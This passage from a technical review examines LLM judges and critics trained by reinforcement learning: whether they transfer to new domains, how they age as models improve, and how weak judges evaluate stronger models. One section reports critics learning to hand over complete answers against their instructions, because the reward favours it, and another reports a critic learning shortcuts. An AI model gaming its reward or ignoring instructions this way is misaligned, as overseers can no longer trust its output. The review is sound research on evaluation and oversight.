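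CompassJudger-1 addressed the loss of instruction following by including general, non-judging instructions in its training data. Its experiment with data mixtures found that too much verdict-only data made the judge's output simplistic, which supports part of the criticism of earlier judges.

The failures that Huang and colleagues reported therefore belong to small judges from 2023, most of them trained on a narrow set of tasks. Later tests show that a trained judge can be misled by polished responses less often than those were. RewardBench includes all 419 LLMBar pairs in its Chat Hard group of 456 pairs, and its overall score is the average of four groups. J1, the 70-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning, scored 93.3% overall, so it must have judged at least 73% of the Chat Hard pairs correctly, even if it made no mistakes in the other groups. The four judges from 2023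 were right on only 30–36% of the LLMBar pairs.

Part of that improvement comes from a better starting model, since Llama-3.3-70B scored 85.4% on RewardBench before J1's training. J1's training data is also closer to the test, because in most of its pairs the worse response answers an altered version of the user's request, much as in LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst sets. J1 was therefore trained on the kind of pair that earlier judges got wrong, so its success on these sets is weak evidence that its skill transfers to unfamiliar kinds of pairs.

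## Do judges and critics trained by reinforcement learning work in new domains?

In the few tests that include the untrained model, reinforcement learning usually raised scores in new domains as well as in the training domain. But the gain in new domains was often much smaller, and in a few cases the score fell. Several well-known results omit the untrained model's score, so they can't show what the training added.

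### From mathematics to code and safety

To study interference between domains, Su and colleagues trained one judge on mathematics pairs alone. This raised its RewardBench accuracy by 9.8 points on mathematics and 4.8 on code, but lowered it by 3.0 on safety. The judge got 47 more of the 984 code pairs right, too large a gain to attribute to chance, and 22 fewer of the 740 safety pairs, a drop that chance could explain.

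About half of the gain therefore carried over to code. A judge can check a proof or a program by working through its steps, but it can't calculate whether a refusal was justified. The training pairs contained no code, so the judge's knowledge of code came from its base model. Practice on mathematics may have taught it to use that knowledge when judging.

### From one image to two

Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes-or-no questions about one image, such as whether it is safe or matches a caption. They then tested it on the same subjects in a different format, using MJ-Bench, where the model sees two images and chooses which is safer or fits the text better.

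One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a correct answer and for reasoning before answering, and the other by supervised learning to output the human label. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

| Judge | Safety, one image | Safety, two images | Matching, one image | Matching, two images |
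|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 72.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 and 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Supervised | 89.5 | 49.4 | 82.3 and 63.3 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 83.7 and 65.0 | 60.6 |

(Two datasets, SeeTRUE and ImageReward, test matching with one image.)

The supervised judge was the best of the three at safety in the familiar format, with one image. With two images, it scored about as well as guessing, 24 points below the model it started from. Its one-image score did not predict this drop. The judge trained by reinforcement learning gained 12.4 points on safety with one image and 9.2 with two. On matching, it gained only 1.2 points with two images, which may not be a real improvement.

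Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training overfits to a format while reinforcement learning teaches the logic of judging. But only their judge trained by reinforcement learning reasons before it answers, so the two judges differ in more than their training method. A supervised judge trained on written reasons would show whether the reasoning or the reinforcement learning made the difference. The supervised judge may also have kept more skill than its score suggests. Rating each response separately restored much of Prometheus's accuracy on pairs, and the same remedy might work for images.

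### Critics trained on code

Xie and colleagues trained CTRL to critique programs and tested it on JudgeBench, where most pairs of responses are about other subjects. CTRL critiqued each response several times, and its choice was the one it labeled "correct" more often. It chose the right response in 64.3% of pairs, about as often as stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Only 42 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs involve coding. Even if CTRL judged all 42 correctly, it must also have judged about 59% of the other pairs correctly, so a critic trained only on programs can judge other subjects better than chance. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, may already have been able to do this. A fair comparison would give the base model the same number of votes, because Xie and colleagues found that extra votes alone raised accuracy.

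McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that contractors had rated "flawless". It identified hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks did not involve code. This shows that the critic was useful outside code, its training domain, and that the contractors had missed many errors. But GPT-4 without critic training might also have found hundreds if asked to look for errors, and the count leaves out false alarms.

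### Critique-RL on university-level questions

Xi and colleagues trained Critique-RL on three mathematics datasets and then tested it on two others. One of these, SVAMP, contains short arithmetic word problems much like those in GSM8K, which was in the training data, so it tests new questions more than a new domain. On SVAMP, the 7-billion-parameter critic raised the actor's accuracy to 89.7%, compared with 83.0% with a critic that had only gone through the imitation stage.

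TheoremQA is a bigger change of domain, with 800 questions that require theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The table shows the actor's accuracy after revision. Every critic has 7 billion parameters.

| Actor | No critic | Imitation only | Critique-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.6% | 29.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 21.4% | 21.6% | 23.5% |

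Imitation training alone produced nearly all of the rise from 21.6% to 30.4%. Reinforcement learning added five more correct answers out of 800.

Even the imitation-only critic may have contributed little to the actor's gains. Only 21.6% of this actor's first answers were right, so a critic that approved every answer would be right 21.6% of the time. The version of CTRL that Xi and colleagues retrained on mathematics was right 21.3% of the time, and the imitation-only critic 24.4%, so both apparently approved almost everything. Yet the actor gained 7.4 points with one and 8.1 with the other. The most likely explanation is that this actor, a reasoning model, benefited from a second attempt whatever the critique contained. Having it revise without any critique would test this.

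The 72-billion-parameter actor gained almost nothing from the imitation-only critic, so a second attempt alone evidently didn't help it much. It answered 15 more questions correctly with Critique-RL than with the imitation-only critic, and the smaller Qwen actor answered seven more. These differences are small but all in the same direction, and they suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved critiques on university-level questions enough to raise accuracy by one or two points.

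Xi and colleagues put more weight on the critic's verdicts. With the reasoning actor, Critique-RL judged 51.1% of first answers correctly, about twice the rate of the other critics. But a critic that rejected every answer would have been right 78.4% of the time. If a critic rejects a share $s$ of the answers at random, its expected accuracy is

$$0.784\,s + 0.216\,(1-s)$$

This equals 51.1% when $s$ is 0.52. Critique-RL could therefore have doubled its accuracy by objecting to about half of the answers, even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. It may well have had some ability to do so, since its verdicts were 93% correct on MATH-500, where approving everything would score 84.6%. Separate accuracy figures for right and wrong answers on TheoremQA would show how much of this ability carried over.

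Xi and colleagues also used their method to train a critic on news summaries, and they describe the improvement as generalisation. The experiment shows that the training method works for another task, but it doesn't test whether a critic's skill transfers to tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Critics that advise agents

An agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools and reading the results. A critic can intervene while the agent is still working, before there is a finished answer to judge. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Caddie to train critics to intervene this way.

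During training, the agent starts a task and is paused at a random step. The critic writes 16 alternative critiques of the work so far, each with an analysis and some advice. The agent then continues from the same point once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and only the critic is updated. After training, the agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task.

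The training questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require linking two to four facts, such as a person's birthplace and the founder of that town's university. One critic trained with an agent that searched 20 supplied passages, and the other with an agent that searched Wikipedia. The critics and agents all started from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

Polezhaev and colleagues then tested both critics on tasks that neither had been trained for. They used 64 questions from DeepDive, a set of difficult research questions that require web searches. They also used 40 retail and 20 airline tasks from τ³, a customer-service benchmark. In these tasks, the agent must talk to a customer, follow company policy and change orders or bookings. The agent attempted each question and task eight times, and the table shows its success rate.

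| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained critic | Passage-trained critic | Wikipedia-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepDive | 27.0% | 28.9% | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, retail | 44.7% | 42.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, airline | 31.3% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, DeepDive | 48.8% | 46.1% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, retail | 50.3% | 53.8% | 59.1% | 58.1% |
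| Qwen3.8-27B, airline | 74.4% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 78.1% |

The untrained critic is the right comparison because it is the same model with the same opportunities to give advice. The trained critics did better than it in 11 of 12 cases, with an average gain of 2.2 points for the passage-trained critic and 4.8 for the Wikipedia-trained one. Judging from the variation between attempts, each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 4.8-point gain is probably real, but the 2.2-point gain could be chance. The standard errors don't account for the choice of tasks, and with only 20 airline tasks, a different selection could change the results considerably.

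The two critics ranked in the opposite order on the questions they trained for. With the supplied passages, training the critic raised the agent's success rate by 23.6 points, from 23.3% with the untrained critic to 46.9%. With Wikipedia, the gain was only 5.1 points. The Wikipedia-trained critic kept almost all of that gain on new tasks, and the other critic transferred less even though it had improved far more at its own task.

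This may be because the supplied passages always contained the evidence, so it was worth searching further. On the open web, an agent must also recognise when it has enough evidence. This would fit the one case in which a trained critic did worse than the untrained one. With the larger agent on DeepDive, the passage-trained critic lowered the success rate from 48.8% to 44.5%. Polezhaev and colleagues found that this agent tends to keep searching after it has found the answer, so advice to search more would distract it. But the drop is also small enough to be due to chance, and the untrained critic lowered the score too.

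In one DeepDive example, the agent had to find the exact title of a paper and had already retrieved it. The untrained critic advised it to check a co-author's university affiliation, and the agent used up its budget doing so. The Wikipedia-trained critic advised it to give the title as its answer. This advice was good, but it included the answer, even though the critic was instructed not to complete the task. The examples show what the critic's advice can do, but not how often it does so, because Polezhaev and colleagues chose them.

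Another critic in the comparison, Agent-RRM, was trained on judgments written by a stronger model. With the larger agent, it lowered the success rate on airline tasks from 74.4% to 49.4%. This resembles the failure of the supervised image judge, but Agent-RRM was designed to review finished attempts. In one retail example, it praised the agent's handling of a plan that the customer had already dropped.

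### The same task with a different agent

The Caddie critic also outperformed the untrained critic when paired with three agents it had not trained with, including the much larger Kimi K3. The gains were 7 to 17 points on MuSiQue with supplied passages, and 0.3, 3.8 and 6.5 points with Wikipedia. The passage-trained critic therefore lost far more of its gain when the task was new than when the agent was new.

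CTRL's results with a new actor are less consistent. When it critiqued GPT-4o's programs, accuracy after one revision was 23.0% on CodeContests, compared with 20.2% with the untrained critic. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy was lower with CTRL (33.4%) than with the untrained critic (35.4%).

Polezhaev and colleagues trained the small Qwen agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving, which raised its success rate without a critic from 21.6% to 49.7%. The existing critic, which had added 25 points to the original agent's score, added only 2.0 points to the trained agent's. Much of the critic's advice must have been specific to this task, and the agent could also learn it by practice. Such advice would be of little use in a different task, such as changing an airline booking.

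The team then trained a new critic with the improved agent. This critic added 13.9 points on the supplied passages but only 3.7 when the same agent searched Wikipedia, so even a change of search tool removed most of the gain.

### From benchmarks to real use

Coding benchmarks count a program as successful if it passes its tests, but in daily work success may mean that a colleague accepts the change. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic of coding agents could move from benchmarks to daily work. The critic predicts the chance of success without writing a critique. It was trained by supervised learning, so the study isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, but it does show how large the gap between a benchmark and real use can be.

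A critic's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.59 on another benchmark, SWE-bench. On real work, it scored 0.48 at predicting which changes users would merge into their code and 0.45 at predicting how much of the agent's code would survive in the final version. The best critics with real-world training data scored 0.64 and 0.69 on the same two predictions.

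Part of this failure may come from the labels. A user can reject good code for reasons unrelated to its quality, or repair bad code before merging it. But training on real outcomes did raise the score, so the outcomes contained some information that the critic had not learned from the benchmark. The benchmark-trained critic was also little use on SWE-bench itself. When it chose among eight attempts at the same task, it was right 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. A critic can get an AUC above 0.5 by recognising which tasks are easy, but this doesn't help it choose between attempts at one task.

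### The tests side by side

The next table gives gains in percentage points unless it says otherwise. The "comparison" column shows what each gain is measured against.

| Judge or critic | Trained on | Tested on | Gain in training domain | Gain in new domain | Comparison | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, Su and colleagues | Mathematics pairs | Code pairs | 9.8 | 4.8 | Untrained model | Single scores |
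| | | Safety pairs | 9.8 | −3.0 | Untrained model | Single scores |
| Image judge, Wu and colleagues | One image, safety | Two images, safety | 12.4 | 9.2 | Untrained model | Single scores |
| | One image, matching | Two images, matching | 3.7 and 9.9 | 1.2 | Untrained model | Single scores |
| Caddie, Polezhaev and colleagues | MuSiQue, passages | Research and customer service | 23.6 | 2.2 | Untrained critic | One critic, eight attempts per task |
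| | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | Research and customer service | 5.1 | 4.8 | Untrained critic | One critic, eight attempts per task |
| Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues | Three mathematics sets | TheoremQA | 6.6 (MATH) | 0.9 | Imitation-only critic | Single scores |
| CTRL, Xie and colleagues | Code | JudgeBench | 3.4 (CodeContests) | Score of 64.3%, not a gain | Untrained critic, for code | Five seeds, for code |
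| CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues | Code | Mostly tasks without code | More bugs found than people | Hundreds of errors, not a gain | Contractors' "flawless" ratings | One count |
| Coding critic, Wang and colleagues | Coding benchmark | Real coding work | AUC of 0.59 | AUC of 0.45–0.48 | Chance (0.50) | Single scores |

All eight attempts in the Caddie tests use the same trained critic, so they show how much the agent's results vary between attempts but not how much they would vary if the critic were retrained. A second critic trained in the same way might transfer better or worse. The rows with single scores have the same limitation, because each gain comes from one trained model, even when it is measured on many test items.

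The gains are also hard to compare because a judge is scored on its own verdicts, while a critic is scored on what an actor or agent does with its advice. Good advice may not raise the critic's score if the task is too hard for the agent.

### What might carry over

The most optimistic explanation is that training teaches general habits of checking, such as comparing each step with the question or withholding approval until the evidence is complete. This would explain why the judge trained on mathematics improved on code, where the same habits apply, but not on safety. Caddie's advice also fits this explanation, since it changed with the task. On DeepDive, the critic mainly advised another search or a final answer, while on customer-service tasks it more often advised checking an order, asking the customer or taking an action.

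Training the critic at varied points in a task also seems to help it transfer. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic only at the moments when the agent asked for advice, it did about as well on MuSiQue but transferred less consistently. They suggest that different agents ask at different moments, so training on one agent's requests covers too few of the situations the critic will face later.

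Critics may also do better if they learn what went wrong as well as whether the work failed. Wang and colleagues trained some of their critics to recognise 24 features of an interaction, including insufficient testing and misunderstood requests. A critic trained only on outcomes scored 7.0 points above chance when choosing among one Claude model's attempts, but 8.1 points below chance when choosing among another's. The best critic trained on both outcomes and features scored above chance for both models, by 3.9 and 2.6 points. But the features didn't guarantee transfer. One version trained on the same features scored 12.3 points below chance when choosing among both models' attempts together.

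A less optimistic explanation is that the base model already knew the new subject. Su et al., Wu et al. and Polezhaev et al. all compare the trained judge with the untrained model, which is meant to account for this. But the comparison controls only for knowledge that the base model uses when prompted. A judge trained on mathematics may learn to solve each problem before comparing the responses, which would help it judge code even if it had learned nothing about finding faults. Researchers could test this by telling the untrained model to solve the problem first. If its score then matched the trained judge's, the training would have taught a procedure that researchers could instead describe in the prompt.

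Training can also change the form of the output and how readily the critic objects. The supervised image judge shows how much a learned output format can hurt performance, and Critique-RL's verdicts on TheoremQA could reflect only a greater readiness to object. Xi and colleagues' imitation-only critic is a partial control because it learned the format without receiving the later rewards. A stricter control would be a critic trained with the same reinforcement learning but with the correct labels shuffled. It would learn the format and length of a good critique but nothing about which responses are right, so any gain in a new domain would have to come from the form of its critiques.

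A critic may also solve the task and give away the answer. When Polezhaev and colleagues tried their method on mathematics problems, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the model receiving its critiques could follow, starting after a few hundred training steps. The reward encourages this behaviour. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one problem, and the other model tries several times with each. It always succeeds with a complete correct solution, succeeds half the time with each of two hints, and always fails with a complete but wrong solution. The rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the correct solution has an advantage of +1.41 and the hints have an advantage of zero. Training then reinforces the solution but not the hints, however good they are.

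A critic that supplies answers would help in a new domain only if it could solve the problems there. Polezhaev and colleagues therefore recommend their method for tasks in which the agent still has to search or act after receiving advice, though they note that tool use doesn't rule out the critic supplying answers. In the DeepDive example, the critic supplied the paper's title, which shows that this can still happen once the evidence is available. To measure the effect, researchers could let the critic answer directly from the same evidence, or remove any final answer from its advice before the agent reads it.

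## Do trained judges keep up with new questions and stronger models?

A judge's work changes even when its subject stays the same. Developers write new questions, and newer models answer them with rarer and less obvious mistakes. In their study of the "shelf life" of trained judges, Singh and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately. They treat a judge's input as a draw from two distributions:

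$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q} \times \mathcal{R} \times \mathcal{R}$$

$\mathcal{Q}$ is the distribution of questions, which vary in subject and difficulty. $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution of responses, which reflect the style and typical mistakes of the models that write them. $\mathcal{R}$ appears twice because the judge compares two responses.

### The design of the study

The questions came from two datasets with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including science, law and philosophy. Nine models each answered every question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the four models that Singh and colleagues call "weak" were right 17–26% of the time, and the five they call "strong" were right 42–50% of the time. The strong models are mostly newer, so switching from weak to strong models' responses simulates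 the arrival of new models. But even the strong models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

Each pair contains a right and a wrong response from the same model, so a judge can't choose by recognising the better model's style. The weak and strong sets cover the same questions, so harder questions can't explain any difference between them. But this matching excludes every problem that the weak models always got wrong. The sets therefore lack problems that only newer models can solve, which are probably the ones where a developer would most need a judge.

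GPT-4o judged each pair several times, and the team kept the pairs where it had reached both right and wrong verdicts. They trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B in three ways: by imitating the right judgments, by DPO on right and wrong ones, and with both losses combined. For each combination of model and method, they trained one judge on weak responses and another on strong ones. The DeepScaleR training sets had 70,000 pairs each. The MMLU-Pro sets had 10,000 each, and the team used them only with the two Mistral models.

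### What the measures compare

Each measure is a difference in consistent accuracy, which counts a judgment as correct only when the judge is right in both orders of presentation. $J_w$ is the judge trained on weak responses, $J_s$ is the judge trained on strong ones, and $A_w$ and $A_s$ are accuracy on weak and strong responses. The last column uses an invented example in which $J_w$ scores 60% on weak responses and 54% on strong ones, and $J_s$ scores 58% and 61%.

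| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | $A_s(J_w) - A_w(J_w)$ | 54 − 60 = −6 |
| Refresh advantage | $A_s(J_s) - A_s(J_w)$ | 61 − 54 = +7 |
| Backward compatibility | $A_w(J_s) - A_w(J_w)$ | 58 − 60 = −2 |
| Compatibility shift | $A_w(J_s) - A_s(J_s)$ | 58 − 61 = −3 |

In this example, the old judge's score drops six points when it evaluates responses from stronger models. Training a new judge on those responses raises the score on them by seven points but lowers the score on older models' responses by two.

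A fifth measure, question generalisation, is a judge's accuracy on new questions minus its accuracy on questions from its training set. The responses are new in both cases. If a judge scores 60% on new questions and 65% on familiar ones, the measure is −5.

### The results

The next table gives the range and average of each measure, calculated from the published scores.

| Measure | DeepScaleR | MMLU-Pro |
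|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −6.2 to −0.9, average −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1, average −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | +0.3 to +7.6, average +4.1 | +1.3 to +4.4, average +2.7 |
| Backward compatibility | −3.3 to +2.1, average −1.1 | −0.2 to +1.4, average +0.7 |
| Compatibility shift | −3.4 to +1.9, average −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4, average −1.0 |
| Question generalisation | −10.2 to +0.6, average −4.9 | −4.5 to −1.1, average −2.8 |

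Every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and retraining on strong responses always helped. Each test has 2,500 pairs, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about two points either way. Many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but all 15 future-proofing values are negative, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Imitation benefited least from newer data, with an average refresh advantage of 1.1 points on DeepScaleR, compared with 5.2 for DPO and 5.8 for the combined loss. With DPO, Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points and the two smaller models gained 7.0 and 4.3, so the scores show no clear effect of size. Singh and colleagues nevertheless write that larger judges gain more from newer data, and they credit a 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO. Their table lists that gain for the smaller Ministral-8B with the combined loss.

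### Harder responses or old habits?

A judge may do worse on responses from stronger models because their mistakes are harder for any judge to find. Or it may have learned to recognize habits of the weak models, such as their typical algebra slips, which no longer helps. A negative future-proofing value doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict it.

The untrained models did not learn the weak models' response patterns through judge training, so a drop in their scores suggests that the responses are harder to judge. Singh and colleagues publish these scores but don't use them in their measures. The table gives averages over the base models and training methods.

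| Judge | DeepScaleR, weak | DeepScaleR, strong | MMLU-Pro, weak | MMLU-Pro, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Trained on weak responses | 54.5% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Trained on strong responses | 53.4% | 55.0% | 46.5% | 47.5% |

On DeepScaleR, untrained models scored 3.5 points lower on responses from strong models than on responses from weak ones, and judges trained on weak responses scored 3.6 points lower. The whole average drop could therefore be due to strong models' responses being harder to judge. Training on weak responses raised scores by 19.4 points on weak responses and 19.3 on strong ones, so nearly all of the gain transferred. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce judges that generalise reliably to stronger models. That is a fair warning about accuracy, but it does not apply to the gain from training.

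The bottom row shows that the type of response in the training data also matters. Judges trained on strong responses did better on strong responses than on weak ones, although strong responses were harder for the untrained models to judge. They beat the judges trained on weak responses by 4.1 points on the same strong pairs, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. On weak DeepScaleR responses they did slightly worse than the judges trained on weak responses, so strong responses weren't better training data in general. On MMLU-Pro they did slightly better on both kinds, so some of the gain there may come from strong responses being better training data overall.

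The untrained models are an imperfect control because their scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. They had little accuracy to lose, so the true effect of difficulty could be larger than 3.5 points. Individual judges also differed widely from the averages. On strong responses, Mistral-24B with the combined loss fell by 6.2 points, compared with 2.7 for its base model, while Ministral-8B with DPO fell by 1.6 points, compared with 4.7 for its base model.

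Evidence that difficulty matters also comes from judges with no special training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted 15 models to decide whether single responses to 4,444 problems were correct. When a stronger model wrote the responses, the judges accepted slightly more of the correct ones but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. As problems got harder, the judges rejected more of the correct responses, but the share of wrong responses they caught showed no clear trend.

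An invented example shows what this means for someone who uses a judge to filter answers. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.85}{0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.3} = 65.4\%$$

A stronger model is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 88% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so 72.5% of the accepted answers are right. Filtering has shrunk the stronger model's lead from 20 percentage points to seven. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemma-2 models, where filtering closed 75.7% of the gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions. A better judge did not always help with strong models' responses, as GPT-4o sometimes improved the results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

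### New questions

On DeepScaleR, the trained judges scored 4.9 points lower on new questions than on familiar ones. The two sets were about equally hard, since the untrained models' scores on them differed by only 0.3 points on average. The trained judges must therefore have learned something about the particular questions in their training data.

The most likely explanation is that the judges memorised the answers. Every training pair contained a correct response, and a judge that has memorised the answer to a problem can check new responses against it. Training made three passes through 70,000 pairs drawn from at most 40,000 problems, so the average problem came up at least five times. Memorising would also explain why the score of Mistral-24B, the largest model, dropped the most on new questions. Trained on strong responses with the combined loss, it scored 81.3% on familiar questions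 and 71.1% on new ones.

Even so, most of what this judge learned was useful on new questions. Its base model scored about 38% on both sets, so training added 44 points on familiar questions and 33 on new ones. Tests that use new questions from familiar datasets, such as Auto-J's, measure the smaller gain, which is the one that matters to users.

In practice, questions and models change together. The judges trained on weak responses averaged 59.1% on weak responses to familiar questions. Their average fell to 54.5% on weak responses to new questions and to 50.9% on strong responses to new questions, so the new questions lowered it slightly more than the new models did.

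### Updating an old judge

Training a new judge for every generation of models is expensive, and it is cheaper to continue training the old one on newer responses. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO, adding one pass through the strong responses. The table gives accuracy on new DeepScaleR questions with strong responses.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after the extra pass | New judge trained on strong responses |
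|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

For the two Mistral models, judges trained from scratch still lead the updated ones by about four points. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' statement that the extra pass largely removed that advantage. The near-zero values they cite match the difference between the updated judge and the old one, which shows that the update barely helped. The judges trained from scratch had three passes through the strong responses, compared with one for the updated judges, so a longer update might have done better.

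Future-proofing improved for all three updated judges, but for the Mistral models this was mostly because accuracy on weak responses fell. Mistral-24B's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 66.8% on weak responses and rose by less than a point on strong ones. Future-proofing is measured as a difference in accuracy, so it can improve without the judge getting better at the new task.

The update was more effective on familiar questions, where it raised accuracy on strong responses by 2.5 to 3.3 points for each model. The strong training set reuses the weak set's questions, so the judges were seeing them for a fourth time. Lowering $\beta$ from 1.0 to 0.1, which let the judges move further from their starting point, made results on new questions worse. On strong responses to those questions, Ministral-8B scored 1.7 points below the old judge and Mistral-24B scored 3.0 points below. New questions may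 therefore be as important to an update as new responses.

Replacing a judge also makes scores harder to compare over time. Singh and colleagues recommend judges trained on strong responses as "drop-in replacements" for older ones, because accuracy on weak responses hardly changes. But two judges that each get 54% of pairs right could both be right on as few as 8% of the pairs. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, examined this problem with Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive versions of the MiniMax M2 model. Upgrading the judge can change a model's score even when the model's responses stay the same, so a team tracking progress would have to run the new judge on the old responses too.

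### When the critic is weaker than the model

Singh and colleagues tested verdicts, while *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) tested critiques. A critique can help a stronger model even if the critic could not have solved the problem, because finding one wrong step may be enough. In the 2026 study, a model that solved 40.0% of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, criticised the answers of a model that solved 71.7%. The stronger model's score rose to 75.0% after revision.

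This test is demanding because the stronger model starts with many right answers that revision could break. By the earlier formula for revision, it gains only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than 2.5 times the share of right answers it breaks. But the two years of AIME have 60 problems in all, so the gain is about two problems. The paper also reports that critiques helped more than using the same amount of computation for extra samples. The gain is therefore less likely to have come only from extra computation, but the stronger model might still benefit from revising its work regardless of what the critique contains.

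Another approach is to make the stronger models' work easier to judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses weaker models to judge debates between stronger ones, where each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. It contrasts debate, which is meant to favour true conclusions, with prover–verifier games, which reward a model for writing solutions with easy-to-follow reasoning that a small verifier can check. Position bias and a preference for longer text can also affect debate judges.

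### Reinforcement learning and open-ended tasks

The shelf-life study included no judges trained by reinforcement learning, and all its questions had a single right answer. The closest evidence on reinforcement learning comes from the Caddie critic of Polezhaev and colleagues, which added little to an agent that had improved since the critic was trained. A new critic trained with the improved agent helped far more. This gain is similar to the refresh advantage, but larger.

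*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic used in reinforcement learning to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to succeed. The model that writes the answers learns from these estimates. The generative critic reasons in words before giving its estimate, while the scalar critic outputs only a number. The generative critic was slightly more accurate on familiar data, and its error was less than half the scalar critic's on AIME 2024, the set least like the training data. The paper suggests that this is why the generative critic's estimates stayed useful as the model changed during training. The results support the earlier argument that generative evaluators handle unfamiliar data better than scalar ones, though only for estimates of success.

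On open-ended tasks, researchers have begun to train the judge alongside the model it evaluates. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained their critic and actor in turns. The actor learns from its own successful revisions, so the critic has to judge a model that keeps changing.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge and a generator against each other on abstracts for medical research grants. The generator learns to write abstracts that pass for genuine ones, and the judge learns to tell the difference. New features of the generator's writing fooled the judge until it adapted. The judge also trained on abstracts from earlier rounds, to help it keep recognizing features it had already learned to spot. Mixing in older examples this way might have limited the updated Mistral judges' losses on weak responses. After training, the generator's abstracts fooled human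 evaluators 55% of the time, up from 44%, though that doesn't mean the research they described was better.

The judge in that experiment had 235 billion parameters and the generator 32 billion, because larger judges had worked better in earlier trials. *TraceForge* (2026) reports on the reverse arrangement, in which a smaller critic had to distinguish a larger model's reasoning from genuine examples. The critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It still scored well on held-out pairs, but the larger model could learn nothing useful from it.

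## Does learning to critique also improve problem solving?

A model that learns to find faults in other models' answers might also make fewer mistakes in its own. Judging and solving require much of the same knowledge, and a model that checks its own steps should catch some errors before it gives its final answer.

### Solving, detecting and explaining

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) distinguished three abilities: producing an answer, detecting that an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. One of its tasks was to add 505,579 and 900,050. A solver has to produce 1,405,629. If the proposed answer is 1,505,629, a detector only has to call it wrong, while a critic has to point out that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The critic can find this by adding 5 and 9 and checking for a carry, without working out the rest of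 the sum.

The main task in the OpenAI study was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The team collected over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 passages. They trained each model to imitate people at every part of the work, including summaries, yes-or-no verdicts, critiques and revisions, so the critic and the summariser were the same model, with the same knowledge.

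The model's critiques helped people find flaws that human writers had planted in some of the summaries. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques from the model (both ±5 points). The summary's writer considered about the same share of the readers' critiques valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so readers were not just accepting whatever the model wrote.

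To compare the three abilities, Saunders and colleagues put them on one scale and measured the gaps:

$$\text{GD} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD} = D - C$$

$G$ stands for generating answers, $D$ for detecting flaws and $C$ for critiquing. In an invented example, a model writes two answers to each question. A random choice between them is good 50% of the time. Choosing with the model's own flaw detector raises this to 65%, and a person who chooses after reading the model's critiques reaches 58%. The GD gap is then 15 points, the GC gap is 8 and the CD gap is 7. The CD gap represents flaws that the model can detect but does not explain well enough for a person to act on.

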